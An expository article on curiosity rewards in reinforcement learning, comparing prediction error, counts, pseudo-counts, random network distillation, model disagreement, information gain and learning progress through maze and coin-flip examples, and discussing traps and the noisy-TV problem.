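# Curiosity as an optimisation target: what agents rewarded for seeking information do

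## What a curiosity reward is

A curiosity reward is a number that a learning program computes from its own experience and tries to maximise, so that it seeks out information. The program may maximise this number alone or add it to its score for a task. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. By the 1960s psychologists had noticed that surprising or complex stimuli prompt animals to explore. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) credits Schmidhuber with the first computational version, in 1991, and Barto and colleagues with firmly establishing its link to reinforcement learning in 2004.

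### A maze with one reward

In a small maze of square cells, for example, the *agent* is the program that decides where to go, and the *environment* is the maze and everything else outside the agent. At each time step the agent receives an *observation*, here a view of the walls around its cell, and picks an *action*, here a move north, south, east or west. The *state* is the full situation, including what lies around the corner, and the observation usually shows only part of it. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent has seen to an action, or to a probability for each action, and learning means changing that rule.

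The exit carries a reward of 1 and every other cell carries 0. The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come. Most designs shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that reaches the exit on its tenth step has a return of 0.9⁹, about 0.39. If it needs twenty steps, the return is about 0.14, so the shorter route has the higher return. Yuan (2022) points out in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that with γ = 0 the agent maximises only the next reward. For curiosity, the discount factor sets how far in the future a discovery can be and still affect what the agent does now.

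Until the agent first finds the exit, every attempt scores 0, so it has nothing to learn from. The common stopgap is to have it act randomly some of the time. Under *ε-greedy* exploration, the agent picks uniformly among all its actions with probability ε, and otherwise takes the action it currently rates best. If the route to the exit runs through ten two-way forks and one wrong turn ends the attempt, random choice succeeds on average once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. With twenty forks it succeeds about once in a million, and with fifty about once in a quadrillion.

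A standard test called DeepSea has exactly this arithmetic. The agent moves through a grid, dropping one row per step and going left or right, and the action that moves it right varies from cell to cell. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) notes that in a grid of N rows, a uniformly random policy finds the treasure with probability 2⁻ᴺ per episode. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) argue that random action is inefficient partly because it ignores uncertainty, so the agent keeps retrying moves it already knows are bad. They argue that efficient learning needs "deep" exploration, in which the agent accepts several unrewarding steps to reach a place where it can learn something.

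A designer could instead add small rewards as hints. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) describes a grid world with small rewards every few steps along the shortest path to the goal, where ε-greedy does well. If the rewards lead into a corner, the agent follows them there and then needs exponentially many episodes to find the goal. To place the rewards well, the designer must already know the way to the goal.

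A misplaced reward does harm even when nobody intended it as a hint. In RiverSwim, another standard test, the agent can stay at the near end of a river and collect 5 points a step, which adds up to 1,000 over a 200-step episode. It can also swim against the current towards a reward of 10,000, but it must swim for many steps without any feedback. The agent has to divide its limited time between taking the known points, which is called *exploitation*, and trying the river, which is called *exploration*.

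### Adding a reward for finding out

The reward at the exit is *extrinsic*: it comes from the environment or the designer and it is for the task. An *intrinsic* reward comes out of the agent's own experience or its own model of the world. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, draw the line by asking who may alter the reward. Whoever writes the learning algorithm has to take the extrinsic reward as given, whereas the intrinsic reward is part of the algorithm and open to redesign. The usual way to combine them, in the notation of Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, is a weighted sum at each time step:

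r = r_e + β × r_i

Here r_e is the extrinsic reward, r_i is the intrinsic reward, and β is the weight on r_i. Because r_i enters the return like any other reward, the agent can plan for it, and will cross a dull corridor to reach an unexplored room.

The weight β sets how much exploring is worth relative to reaching the exit. Suppose a maze has 60 cells, r_i is 1 when the agent enters a cell for the first time and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting. With β = 0.01, seeing the whole maze is worth at most 0.6, less than reaching the exit. With β = 0.1, it is worth up to 6, and if the exit ends the episode, the agent earns more by visiting every other cell first. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes β as typically fixed and tuned by hand, although its value can strongly affect learning and the right balance may shift between tasks,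 stages of training and states.

A motivation can arise inside an animal and still be extrinsic. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) gives the example of hunger, which is internal but extrinsic because it concerns food, an outcome outside the animal. The same survey describes extrinsic reward as a fixed function of the environment that doesn't depend on the agent's past experience. A curiosity reward does depend on that experience, so the agent's own learning changes the reward it is optimising. A cell that earns a reward on the first visit earns little on the tenth.

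Not every intrinsic reward aims at information. *Empowerment*, for instance, measures how much the agent's actions influence what it will observe later, and an agent can keep plenty of influence without learning anything. The term "curiosity reward" applies only to intrinsic rewards meant to make the agent seek information, whether the designer measures that information by novelty, surprise, improvement in the agent's predictions or change in its beliefs.

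A reward meant to encourage exploration may not produce it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) treats exploration as what an agent learns by acting, including what it learns about actions it never takes. The paper separates the policy that would earn the most reward from the difficulty of finding that policy in training. When a curious agent explores less than intended, someone has to work out which of the two is the cause, because better training will not fix a reward whose best policy is to learn nothing.

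### Bonus, sole goal or subgoal

In the weighted sum, curiosity is a means to completing the task. The designer wants the agent to get out of the maze, adds the bonus because the exit is hard to find, and judges the result by the extrinsic score. If the bonus shrinks as the maze becomes familiar, the extrinsic reward comes to dominate without the designer having to adjust the weights.

Some designers drop r_e and leave curiosity as the sole goal. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) was an early systematic test of agents trained purely on intrinsic reward, in 54 environments including Atari games, Super Mario Bros. and 3D navigation. Theorists study a related, idealised design called the *knowledge-seeking agent*. It assigns a probability to each world it might be in, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and picks the actions it expects to change them most. It has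 no task score to mark when it has learned enough.

An agent may also seek information without being rewarded for it, because the information helps it reach another goal. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) fine-tuned a language model of 3 billion parameters to play three slot machines with unknown odds, with its winnings as the only reward. The odds changed every 30 episodes on average. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is play by someone who knows the odds, the model scored 0.70. Thompson sampling, a classical method with exploration built in, scored 0.61. The model's score fell to 0.04 when the odds changed after every episode, and to −0.05 when its memory held only 32 tokens, neither distinguishable from random play. So the model seems to explore when what it learns will be useful again and it can remember it. The evidence is indirect,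 because Rentschler and Roberts infer exploration mostly from reward. Each test also began with the model's memory full of random play, which may have supplied some of the early discoveries.

This is compatible with *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), although the two seem to conflict. The work argues that pure reward maximisers cannot have any intrinsic drive to explore, and that they must give up reward to get information. The slot-machine player does so because it expects the information to bring more reward later, which can't happen if the odds change before it can use what it has learned. An agent with curiosity as a subgoal therefore has a reason to stop exploring when it no longer expects information to increase its reward, while an agent with curiosity as its sole goal has no such stopping rule. Watching the two agents explore a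 maze for a few hours might not reveal which is which.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a corridor in the maze ends at a closed door, with a lamp beside it that flashes red or green at random. The agent can't predict what is behind the door or what colour the next flash will be. One look behind the door tells it what is there. Once it has seen enough flashes to learn how often red comes up, seeing more won't help it predict the next one.

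Uncertainty about something like the door is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from the agent's ignorance and more data would remove it. The lamp is random, so uncertainty about it is *aleatoric* and remains however much data the agent collects. If a reward doesn't distinguish between the two, the agent can keep watching the lamp indefinitely, a failure known as the noisy-TV problem. Hou and colleagues observe that the two are hard to tell apart in practice, and that many methods need strong assumptions about the environment or a great deal of data to filter out the noise.

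Young (2026) argues in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that whether more data can reduce an uncertainty depends on where the data come from. In Young's example, there are two sites and one hidden fair bit. Readings at the first site are coin flips unrelated to the bit, while a reading at the second site is the bit itself. Someone who samples only at the first site therefore learns nothing about the bit, however many readings they take, but a single reading at the second site reveals it. *Information gain* measures in bits how far an observation moves beliefs about which world this is, so a reading has an information gain of 0 at the first site and 1 at the second.

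More data reduces uncertainty only if the data are relevant to what is uncertain. This is awkward for a classifier with a fixed stream of training examples, but it is nearly the whole problem for a curious agent, because the agent's policy determines which data it collects. An agent that stays in the north wing of a building will never observe the south wing, however long it explores. For an agent that chooses its own actions, "epistemic" uncertainty is therefore best read as uncertainty that some observation within its reach would remove.

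A second dispute is over whether error counts as aleatoric when the lamp follows a rule too complicated for the agent's model to represent. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes one school that says it does, because the best model of that type would still make the error, and another that says it doesn't, because a richer type of model would not. The second view is a warning to designers that what looks like noise when the model is small may be something a larger model could learn.

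### Traps

An agent that explores may enter a *trap*, a state from which it cannot return to the rest of the environment. An environment without traps is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) note in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that an agent in an ergodic environment can eventually recover from any mistake. They found that most exploration algorithms with proven guarantees assumed ergodicity as if it were a harmless technicality, but that it rarely holds in problems of practical interest. Their counterexample was a robot helicopter, which cannot recover by itself after a crash.

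The ergodicity assumption allows a curiosity algorithm simply to favour states that the agent has rarely visited. Such an algorithm gives an unvisited pit the same priority as an unvisited corridor. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) complain that much of the field "assumes away the problem", and that algorithms built for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in real ones.

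Small risks add up. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, imagine a delivery robot with a short route through a crowd, where on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys it, and a slower route with no such danger. The short route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the slow one 80. But a robot that always takes the short route has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips, and less than 1% of surviving 500. (Baumann and colleagues mostly use "ergodic" in a related but different sense, that the average over time for one agent equals the average over many agents.)

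Whether a state is a trap can depend on whether someone is there to rescue the agent. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the agent an extra action that calls a human to retrieve it from a state it cannot leave. A simulator that restarts after every fall has much the same effect, since an agent that falls into a pit loses only one episode. Good results in such a simulator are very weak evidence of how the same agent would perform with a body it can break.

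### Open-ended or self-destructive

The question of whether a curiosity-maximising agent would be open-ended or self-destructive combines several questions. An agent is *open-ended* if it keeps producing behaviour or results that are both new and learnable, without a fixed end. Watching the lamp doesn't qualify, because its flashes are new but teach the agent nothing. Nor does walking laps of a familiar corridor, where nothing is new. Much human curiosity is not open-ended either. Ady and colleagues stress that curiosity about a particular question stops when the answer arrives, and that a reader keeps going because of the bookshop, where one finished book leads to another. In a finite maze that never changes, an agent eventually runs out of things to learn whatever its reward, so open-endedness depends on the environment as well as on the agent.

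"Self-destructive" can mean that the agent *stalls*. It is intact and free to move, but it stops learning because it is watching the lamp or has already learned the whole maze.

It can also mean that the agent *gives up its other objectives*. In this case, the agent may explore very well but leave the exit unused. An agent whose only goal is curiosity has no other objective to give up, but the things its designer or the people around it cared about still suffer.

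It can also mean that the agent is *destroyed or disabled*. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of "destroyed" open, but offer two possible readings. Either all later rewards are zero, or later observations and rewards no longer depend on what the agent does. They call an agent "incapacitated" if it has permanently lost the ability to bring about its own destruction. A capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before this was true of it. In the maze, the agent at the bottom of the pit is destroyed and the one in a locked, padded cell is incapacitated.

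A count of new cells per hour quickly shows a stall, but detecting the neglected exit requires checking the extrinsic score. A designer who catches either problem in time can change the reward and continue, but changing the reward doesn't help once the agent has fallen into the pit.

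## Choosing what to reward

The intrinsic term r_i in the weighted sum can be any number the agent can compute from its experience. The main candidates are prediction error, visit counts, random network distillation, disagreement between models, information gain and learning progress. Each of them will send an agent into a room unlike any it has seen. They differ in how they treat both randomness and places the agent has seen but cannot yet predict. An example with three coins shows these differences.

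### Three coins

Suppose the agent can flip any of three coins. The agent knows that the first is fair. The second is a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, with even odds. The third is a biased coin that comes up heads either 90% or 10% of the time, again with even odds.

The *surprise* of an observation x is −log₂ p(x) bits, where p(x) is the probability the agent gave x beforehand. The agent gives heads a probability of ½ before the first flip of any coin, so that flip carries 1 bit of surprise.

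Information gain compares the agent's beliefs before and after the flip. Write p(h) for the probability that the agent gives to a hypothesis h about the coin, and p(h | x) for the probability it gives to h after seeing x. Then

IG(x) = Σ p(h | x) × log₂ [p(h | x) / p(h)]

where the sum runs over the hypotheses. Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, from the old beliefs to the new. It is zero only if the observation leaves the beliefs where they were. Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 to judge an experiment by the information gain one should expect from it.

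The agent has only one hypothesis about the fair coin, so every flip gives 0 information gain but 1 bit of surprise. The first flip of the trick coin takes the agent from even odds to certainty, a gain of log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. After that the agent can predict every flip, so both surprise and gain are 0.

The biased coin falls in between. If the first flip is heads, the agent's belief in the heads bias rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the gain is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. Tails gives the same gain by symmetry. The other 0.47 bits of surprise come from randomness that would remain even if the agent knew the bias. On the second flip, the expected surprise is 0.68 bits and the expected gain is 0.21 bits. With more flips, the expected surprise approaches 0.47 bits per flip and the expected gain approaches 0.

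A second flip that contradicts the first brings the agent back to even odds. The agent is less certain than before, but its information gain is 0.74 bits because KL measures how far its beliefs moved, whether or not they became more certain. Information gain equals the fall in uncertainty only when averaged over everything the agent might see.

### Prediction error

For prediction error as a reward, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, cite a paper that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. The agent trains a *forward model*, a network that takes the current state s and the action a and predicts the next state. After each step it compares the prediction ŝ′ with the state s′ that actually followed, and the reward is the squared distance between them:

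r_i = ‖ŝ′ − s′‖²

The idea is to send the agent where its model is poor, since new data should improve the model most there. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction for the fair coin is 0.5, and every flip gives a reward of 0.25, however many times the agent flips it. The trick coin gives 0.25 on the first flip and nothing once the model has learned which coin it is. The biased coin's reward starts at 0.25 and eventually averages 0.09 per flip. In the long run the fair coin gives the most reward, although it is the only one of the three from which the agent has nothing to learn.

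When the state is a camera image, predicting every pixel causes trouble even with things less random than a coin toss. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves in a breeze. The agent can't predict where each leaf will be, so it stays curious about the leaves, although they have no effect on it. Pathak and colleagues designed the *Intrinsic Curiosity Module* (ICM) to ignore such things.

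ICM works on compressed images. An encoder network φ turns the image before the action and the image after it into two vectors of 288 numbers each. An *inverse model* looks at both vectors and guesses which action the agent took. Training adjusts the encoder and the inverse model together to improve this guess, which gives the encoder a reason to keep whatever reveals the agent's own actions and no reason to keep the leaves. A forward model then predicts the second vector from the first vector and the action, and its error is the reward:

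r_i = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ̂(s′) is the predicted vector and η is a scaling factor. All the networks train at the same time, with a weight of 0.8 on the inverse model's error and 0.2 on the forward model's. Without the guessing task, the encoder could bring the forward model's error to zero by turning every image into the same vector.

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM on a nine-room map in the 3D game Doom, where the only extrinsic reward was in one fixed place. When agents started in the farthest room, about 350 steps from the reward by the best route, neither those without curiosity nor those rewarded for pixel error ever found it. ICM agents reached a perfect score in 66% of runs, presumably two out of three, since there were three runs per method.

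Inverse-dynamics features cover less than their designers wanted. Pathak and colleagues say a good feature space should cover what the agent controls and what can affect the agent, such as someone else's vehicle, and omit the rest. But that vehicle's position reveals little about which action the agent has just taken, so nothing in the training makes the encoder keep it. A designer therefore cannot rely on these features to make an agent curious about traffic.

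Learned features may not be worth the trouble. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* compared forward models that predict raw pixels, inverse-dynamics features, the features of a variational autoencoder (an image-compressing network), or the outputs of an untrained random network. Burda and colleagues report that random features typically work as well as any of the others.

ICM would probably reward coin flips about as much as plain prediction error does. A coin that has turned from heads to tails is evidence that the agent flipped it rather than waited, so the face helps the inverse model infer the action, and the encoder is likely to keep it.

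### Counts and pseudo-counts

A count-based reward needs no prediction. The agent keeps a table of how often it has visited each state, and the reward falls as the count N rises:

r_i = 1/√N(s)

The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty of an estimate typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. This reward hardly distinguishes the three coins. After 100 flips, each face of the fair coin has come up about 50 times and gives a reward of 0.14. The trick coin has shown one face 100 times and gives 0.10. The biased coin averages about 0.13. All three rewards fade as the agent sees the faces more often, whether or not it has learned anything about the coin.

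A table also fails when states rarely repeat. Two frames of a video game are seldom identical, so nearly every count would be 0. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*, which they get from a *density model*. This is a model that assigns each frame a probability in the light of the frames so far. The agent reads off the probability ρ of the current frame, trains the model on that frame once, and reads off the new probability ρ′. It then works out what count would have produced the same rise. A frame that has come up N times out of n has a frequency of N/n, and one more sighting raises this to (N + 1)/(n + 1). Setting these equal to ρ and ρ′ and solving for N gives

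N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If the density model only counts frames, the pseudo-count equals the true count. A frame seen once in ten has a probability of 1/10, which rises to 2/11 when it is seen again, and the formula returns exactly 1. A model that generalises can also give a pseudo-count to a room the agent has never visited. Suppose it gives the room a probability of 0.02 because the room resembles others, and raises this to 0.03 after one look. The pseudo-count is then 1.94, so the agent treats the room as if it had already been there about twice.

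Bellemare and colleagues gave agents a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the frame's pseudo-count. A completely new frame therefore earned 0.5 and a frame with a pseudo-count of 1 earned about 0.05. They checked the pseudo-counts in the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and grew roughly in line with the real count, but remained only a fraction of its size. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and few rewards, an agent with the bonus learned within 50 million frames to travel through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. Agents trained with random network distillation later got further.

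Seeing a frame must never lower the probability the density model gives it, because the formula would then return a negative count. The model also has to learn more and more slowly, as *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) points out in applying the method to neural networks. A simple model might instead move every estimate 1% of the way towards the latest frame, however long it has been running. The pseudo-count for a room where the agent spends a tenth of its time would then settle at about 10, even after a million visits. The bonus would never fade, and the reward curve would not show that the density model was at fault.

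Pseudo-counts are closer to information gain than their name suggests. Bellemare and colleagues define *prediction gain* as log ρ′ − log ρ, the rise in the log-probability of a frame when the model trains on it. They prove that, for a suitable mixture of density models, information gain is at most the prediction gain, which is at most 1/N̂. The biased coin is consistent with the first bound, since its first flip has an information gain of 0.53 bits and a prediction gain of log₂(0.82/0.5), or 0.71 bits. The reward for flipping the fair coin depends heavily on the density model. A model that tallies flips rewards them as a table of counts would, but if the model already has the right odds and doesn't update, the pseudo-count is infinite and the reward is 0.

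### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) also measures novelty, but without a count or a density model. Burda and colleagues start from the observation that a neural network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data. The size of the error is therefore a rough measure of how unfamiliar an input is, whatever the network is trained to predict.

The designer creates a *target* network f with random weights and never trains it. Given an observation, it outputs a vector of numbers with no particular meaning. A second network, the *predictor* f̂, trains on the agent's observations to produce the same vector. The reward for arriving at s′ is the remaining error:

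r_i = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

In a test on images of handwritten digits, Burda and colleagues trained the predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of that digit it trained on, the smaller its error on new ones. Ordinary gradient training did not generalise so far that the predictor matched the target on every possible input. This addresses the objection that a strong enough optimiser might find such a predictor, after which nothing would ever look new.

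Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction error may be high. The network may have been trained on too little similar data, the target may be random, the network may be too simple or lack information it needs, or training may have failed to find the best fit. Only a shortage of data is a good reason to explore. In random network distillation (RND), the target is a fixed function of the observation, so it isn't random, and the designer can choose one simple enough for the predictor to represent. High error can then still come from a shortage of data or from imperfect training.

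The target cannot adapt to its inputs, so the designer first has to bring observations to a common scale by subtracting a running mean, dividing by a running standard deviation and clipping the result to between −5 and 5. Otherwise, the target's output may hardly vary between observations and so carry little information about them. Burda and colleagues also divide the reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns, because the reward's raw size differs greatly between environments and over time. The weight β therefore multiplies a rescaled error, and a value of β that suits one measure of curiosity may not suit another.

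For the coins, RND rewards the agent until the predictor has learned what heads and tails look like, and then gives no reward. If the agent has already seen both faces on some other coin, the first flip of the trick coin brings no reward, although it carries one bit of information. RND measures whether an observation is familiar, regardless of whether the agent could have predicted it. In the maze, an agent that has looked into every room but hasn't learned which door leads where would get little reward for finding out.

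### Disagreement between models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, return to forward models, but train several of them on the same task. Each starts from different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience. Where data are plentiful the models converge on the same prediction, and where data are scarce they differ. The reward is the variance of their predictions around the average prediction f̄:

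r_i = (1/k) Σ ‖f_j(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

where the sum runs over the k models. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta used five, and had them predict random features in the games.

Randomness in the world doesn't keep this reward high. After enough flips of a fair coin, every model predicts the average, 0.5, and the variance between their predictions drops to zero. Suppose an ideal ensemble splits evenly between the hypotheses about each coin. For the fair coin, all the models predict 0.5, so the reward is 0. For the trick coin, half predict 1 and half predict 0, which gives a variance of 0.25. For the biased coin, half predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, which gives 0.16. The squared error on the first flip was 0.25 for every coin. The variance is the part of that error due to ignorance, and the rest is noise, which is 0.09 for the biased coin. This reward ranks the coins in the same order as information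 gain does.

Five real networks are a much cruder tool. They start with arbitrary differences rather than one hypothesis each, and they may all generalise from familiar rooms in the same wrong way. If they do, they will make the same predictions about a room that none of them has trained on, and the agent will have no reason to go there.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta also tried rewarding the variance of the models' errors instead of the variance of their predictions, and this did markedly worse. Two models can have errors of the same size even when their predictions are far apart, for example if one places the agent too far left and the other places it too far right by the same amount.

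Unlike the rewards described so far, disagreement doesn't depend on the state that follows the action, so the agent can compute it before acting. The agent can also calculate how a small change in the action would change the reward, and use that to adjust its policy instead of learning by trial and error. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta used this to train a real robot arm to interact with objects. They showed it only over short horizons, because a forward model that takes its own predictions as input is hard to train for long sequences.

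### Information gain in practice

An agent that picks between three coins can list its hypotheses and update each by Bayes' rule. For an agent that learns from images or joint angles, a hypothesis is one complete setting of a network's weights. Updating a probability for every setting is out of the question. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME* (the name stands for Variational Information Maximizing Exploration), approximate it with a *Bayesian neural network*, in which each weight has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single value. These means and deviations together stand for the agent's *posterior*, its beliefs after the data so far. The reward is the distance that one observation moves them:

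r_i = KL(beliefs after s′ ‖ beliefs before s′)

The procedure repeats over rounds of training:

1. The agent acts, and stores the state, the action and the next state in a pool of recent experience.
2. For each such step it estimates how the means and deviations would change if the network trained on that step alone. It takes one approximate update and doesn't retrain the network.
3. It computes the KL between the old and the new values, divides it by a typical KL from recent rounds, and adds the result to the extrinsic reward with a weight η.
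4. At the end of the round it retrains the network on samples from the pool, and then improves the policy with any standard algorithm.

The KL divergence has a simple form because the approximation treats the weights as independent. If σ stays the same, a weight whose mean moves by Δμ adds (Δμ)²/2σ². The same movement therefore adds more when σ is small, meaning the weight's value was already nearly certain.

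With an exact posterior, VIME's reward for the coins would match the definition exactly. With an approximate posterior, it rewards changes in the approximation. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) changed only how the network represents its uncertainty, and exploration improved considerably on all three tasks tested. So a disappointing result from an information-gain reward may reflect a poor posterior more than a poor objective. The same caution applies to a comparison in the ICM paper, where VIME averaged 46% on a version of the Doom map that ICM solved every time. The two rewards were used with different learning algorithms, and the VIME figures came from another paper.

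Dividing by recent values also changes what the agent maximises. As the network learns its environment, every KL shrinks, but so does the value it is divided by, so an average step may keep earning about the same reward. Houthooft and colleagues argue that the differences between steps still vanish, so the bonus stops affecting what the agent does. That is a fair answer if episodes have a fixed length, but if reaching the exit ends the episode, a constant bonus per step rewards the agent for staying in the maze.

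### Learning progress and compression progress

Learning progress is the fall in error that comes from learning. If e_n is the agent's error about some event after n observations, then one more observation earns

r_i = e_n − e_{n+1}

Burda and colleagues credit this idea, too, to a 1991 paper by Schmidhuber. It is meant to steer the agent away from both what it has mastered, where the error stays low, and what it cannot master, where the error stays high. Measured in squared error, an agent that updates its beliefs perfectly makes no progress on the fair coin. It makes 0.25 at once on the trick coin. On the biased coin, its expected progress is 0.10 on the first flip and 0.16 in total.

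Learning progress is hard to measure, and in 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to do it. Hou, An and Du's 2025 method, Learning Progress Monitoring, is a recent attempt. It retrains a forward model every N steps and uses a second network, the error model, to predict how large an error the previous version of the forward model would have made in a given situation. The error model learns this from a queue of recent errors. The reward is the predicted error minus the current forward model's actual error, both as logarithms, and it is zero until the queue is full.

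Hou and colleagues use an average over past errors rather than the simpler method of saving the old forward model and running it again. They argue that a single old model may have been right by luck, so the difference in error can be negative even when the agent has learned something. Averaging avoids this. Assuming well-behaved Gaussian noise, they prove that the reward is always at least a fixed fraction of the information gain, and that each is zero only when the other is. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but a lower bound is weaker than that phrase suggests, because one observation could still earn more reward than another while teaching the agent less.

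The sign of the difference matters as well. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the usual formula may be suboptimal and that the agent should maximise the size of the change in either direction. If somebody rebuilds one wing of the maze, the agent's error there jumps, the signed formula gives a negative reward, and the agent avoids the place where it now has most to learn. The absolute value corrects this, but it also rewards every small fluctuation in measured error, and such fluctuations occur even when the agent is predicting a fair coin.

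*Compression progress*, a variant that Schmidhuber proposed later, looks at the agent's whole history instead of a single event. Houthooft and colleagues write it as

r_i = C(history; old model) − C(history; new model)

where C is the number of bits needed to store the history with the help of the model. A hundred flips of the biased coin take 100 bits for an agent that hasn't noticed the bias and about 47 for one that has, so noticing it earns 53 bits. The history is the same in both terms, which means an agent can earn this reward by thinking harder about old data, without observing anything new. Houthooft and colleagues show that if the agent's posterior is exact, compression progress becomes the KL of information gain with old and new beliefs swapped. They found no significant difference between the two in their experiments.

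### Whether people follow learning progress

The roboticists Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer suggested that the human brain also computes learning progress, and that a person's curiosity about an activity is proportional to how fast they are improving at it. *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, adds that there is no agreed way to compute progress, and that several mechanisms would fit the hypothesis.

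Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, tested it on 382 people in an online game. On each turn, the player saw a monster from one of four families, guessed which of two foods it liked, and immediately learned whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. In the next, they differed in two features, but only one determined the food. In the third, the two features together determined it. In the last, the food was random, so there was nothing to learn. Everyone played 15 compulsory turns with each family, then chose which family to play on each of 250 more turns. Ten and colleagues told 196 of the players to learn as much as they could for a test at the end, and the other 186 to play whatever they liked.

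The players who expected a test spent 37% of their free turns on the random family, more than on any other, and about 20% on each of the two easiest. Those who didn't expect a test spent the most turns on the easiest family (33%) and 23% on the random one. Of these players, 52 out of 186 still mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 out of 196 of those who expected a test. In both groups, choosing activities of intermediate difficulty was associated with the best results.

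The people who were trying hardest to learn gave the random family the most time, though they would soon have dropped it if they were simply maximising learning progress. Ten and colleagues' evidence for learning progress comes from statistical models of the choices. The best-fitting models included both learning progress and the player's current success rate, which people seem to use to avoid games that are too easy. Poli, Meyer and colleagues later found, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, that people stayed longer in an environment while they were learning faster there, but that novelty also affected where they went next. These results give some support to designs that combine two signals, though a person's reasons for choosing a game are weak evidence about what a robot should maximise.

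### What each reward needs

The rewards that come closest to measuring learning tend to need more computation. Burda and colleagues say that methods based on counts, pseudo-counts, information gain or prediction gain are hard to run across many parallel copies of an environment, which was one reason they designed RND. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that, in its comparison, ICM used 2.21 million parameters for its features and 2.65 million for its forward model, while the disagreement ensemble used 26.47 million.

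Measuring disagreement takes extra computation, which brings little benefit when the world is nearly deterministic. In Atari games with almost no randomness, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta found that disagreement performed only as well as prediction error or slightly better. The extra computation is worthwhile when the agent can reach a source of randomness like the fair coin, or when seeing a place is not enough to understand it.

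| Reward | Models to train | Memory or posterior | Computation for each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (ICM) | Encoder, inverse model and forward model | None beyond the training data | One pass through the encoder and the forward model |
| Counts | None | A table with an entry for every state | One look-up, but useless if states rarely repeat |
| Pseudo-counts | Density model | The density model stands in for the table | Two probability readings with a training update between them |
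| RND | Predictor (the target stays fixed) | Running averages for scaling | One pass through each of two networks |
| Disagreement | Several forward models, five in the original | The spread of the models is a rough posterior | One pass through every model, with no need to take the action first |
| Information gain (VIME) | Bayesian forward model | A posterior with two numbers per weight, and a pool of recent experience | An approximate belief update for every step |
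| Learning progress (Learning Progress Monitoring) | Forward model and error model | A store of experience and a queue of recent errors | One pass through each model |
| Compression progress | A model of the whole history | The whole history | Encoding the history twice, with the old model and with the new |

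## Testing whether noise distracts the agent

An agent rewarded for prediction error would keep flipping the fair coin indefinitely. A television showing random static has the same effect on a larger scale. It produces larger errors than anything else in the maze, so the agent stays in front of it and learns nothing. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* explains this noisy-TV problem in terms of *entropy*, the average surprise of a random outcome. If the reward is surprise, even an agent with a perfect model earns the entropy of whatever it watches, so it seeks out the most random thing it can find. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip, while a screen of 200 pixels, each black or white at random, has 200 bits per frame.

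The source doesn't have to be truly random, since anything the agent's model keeps failing to predict has the same effect.

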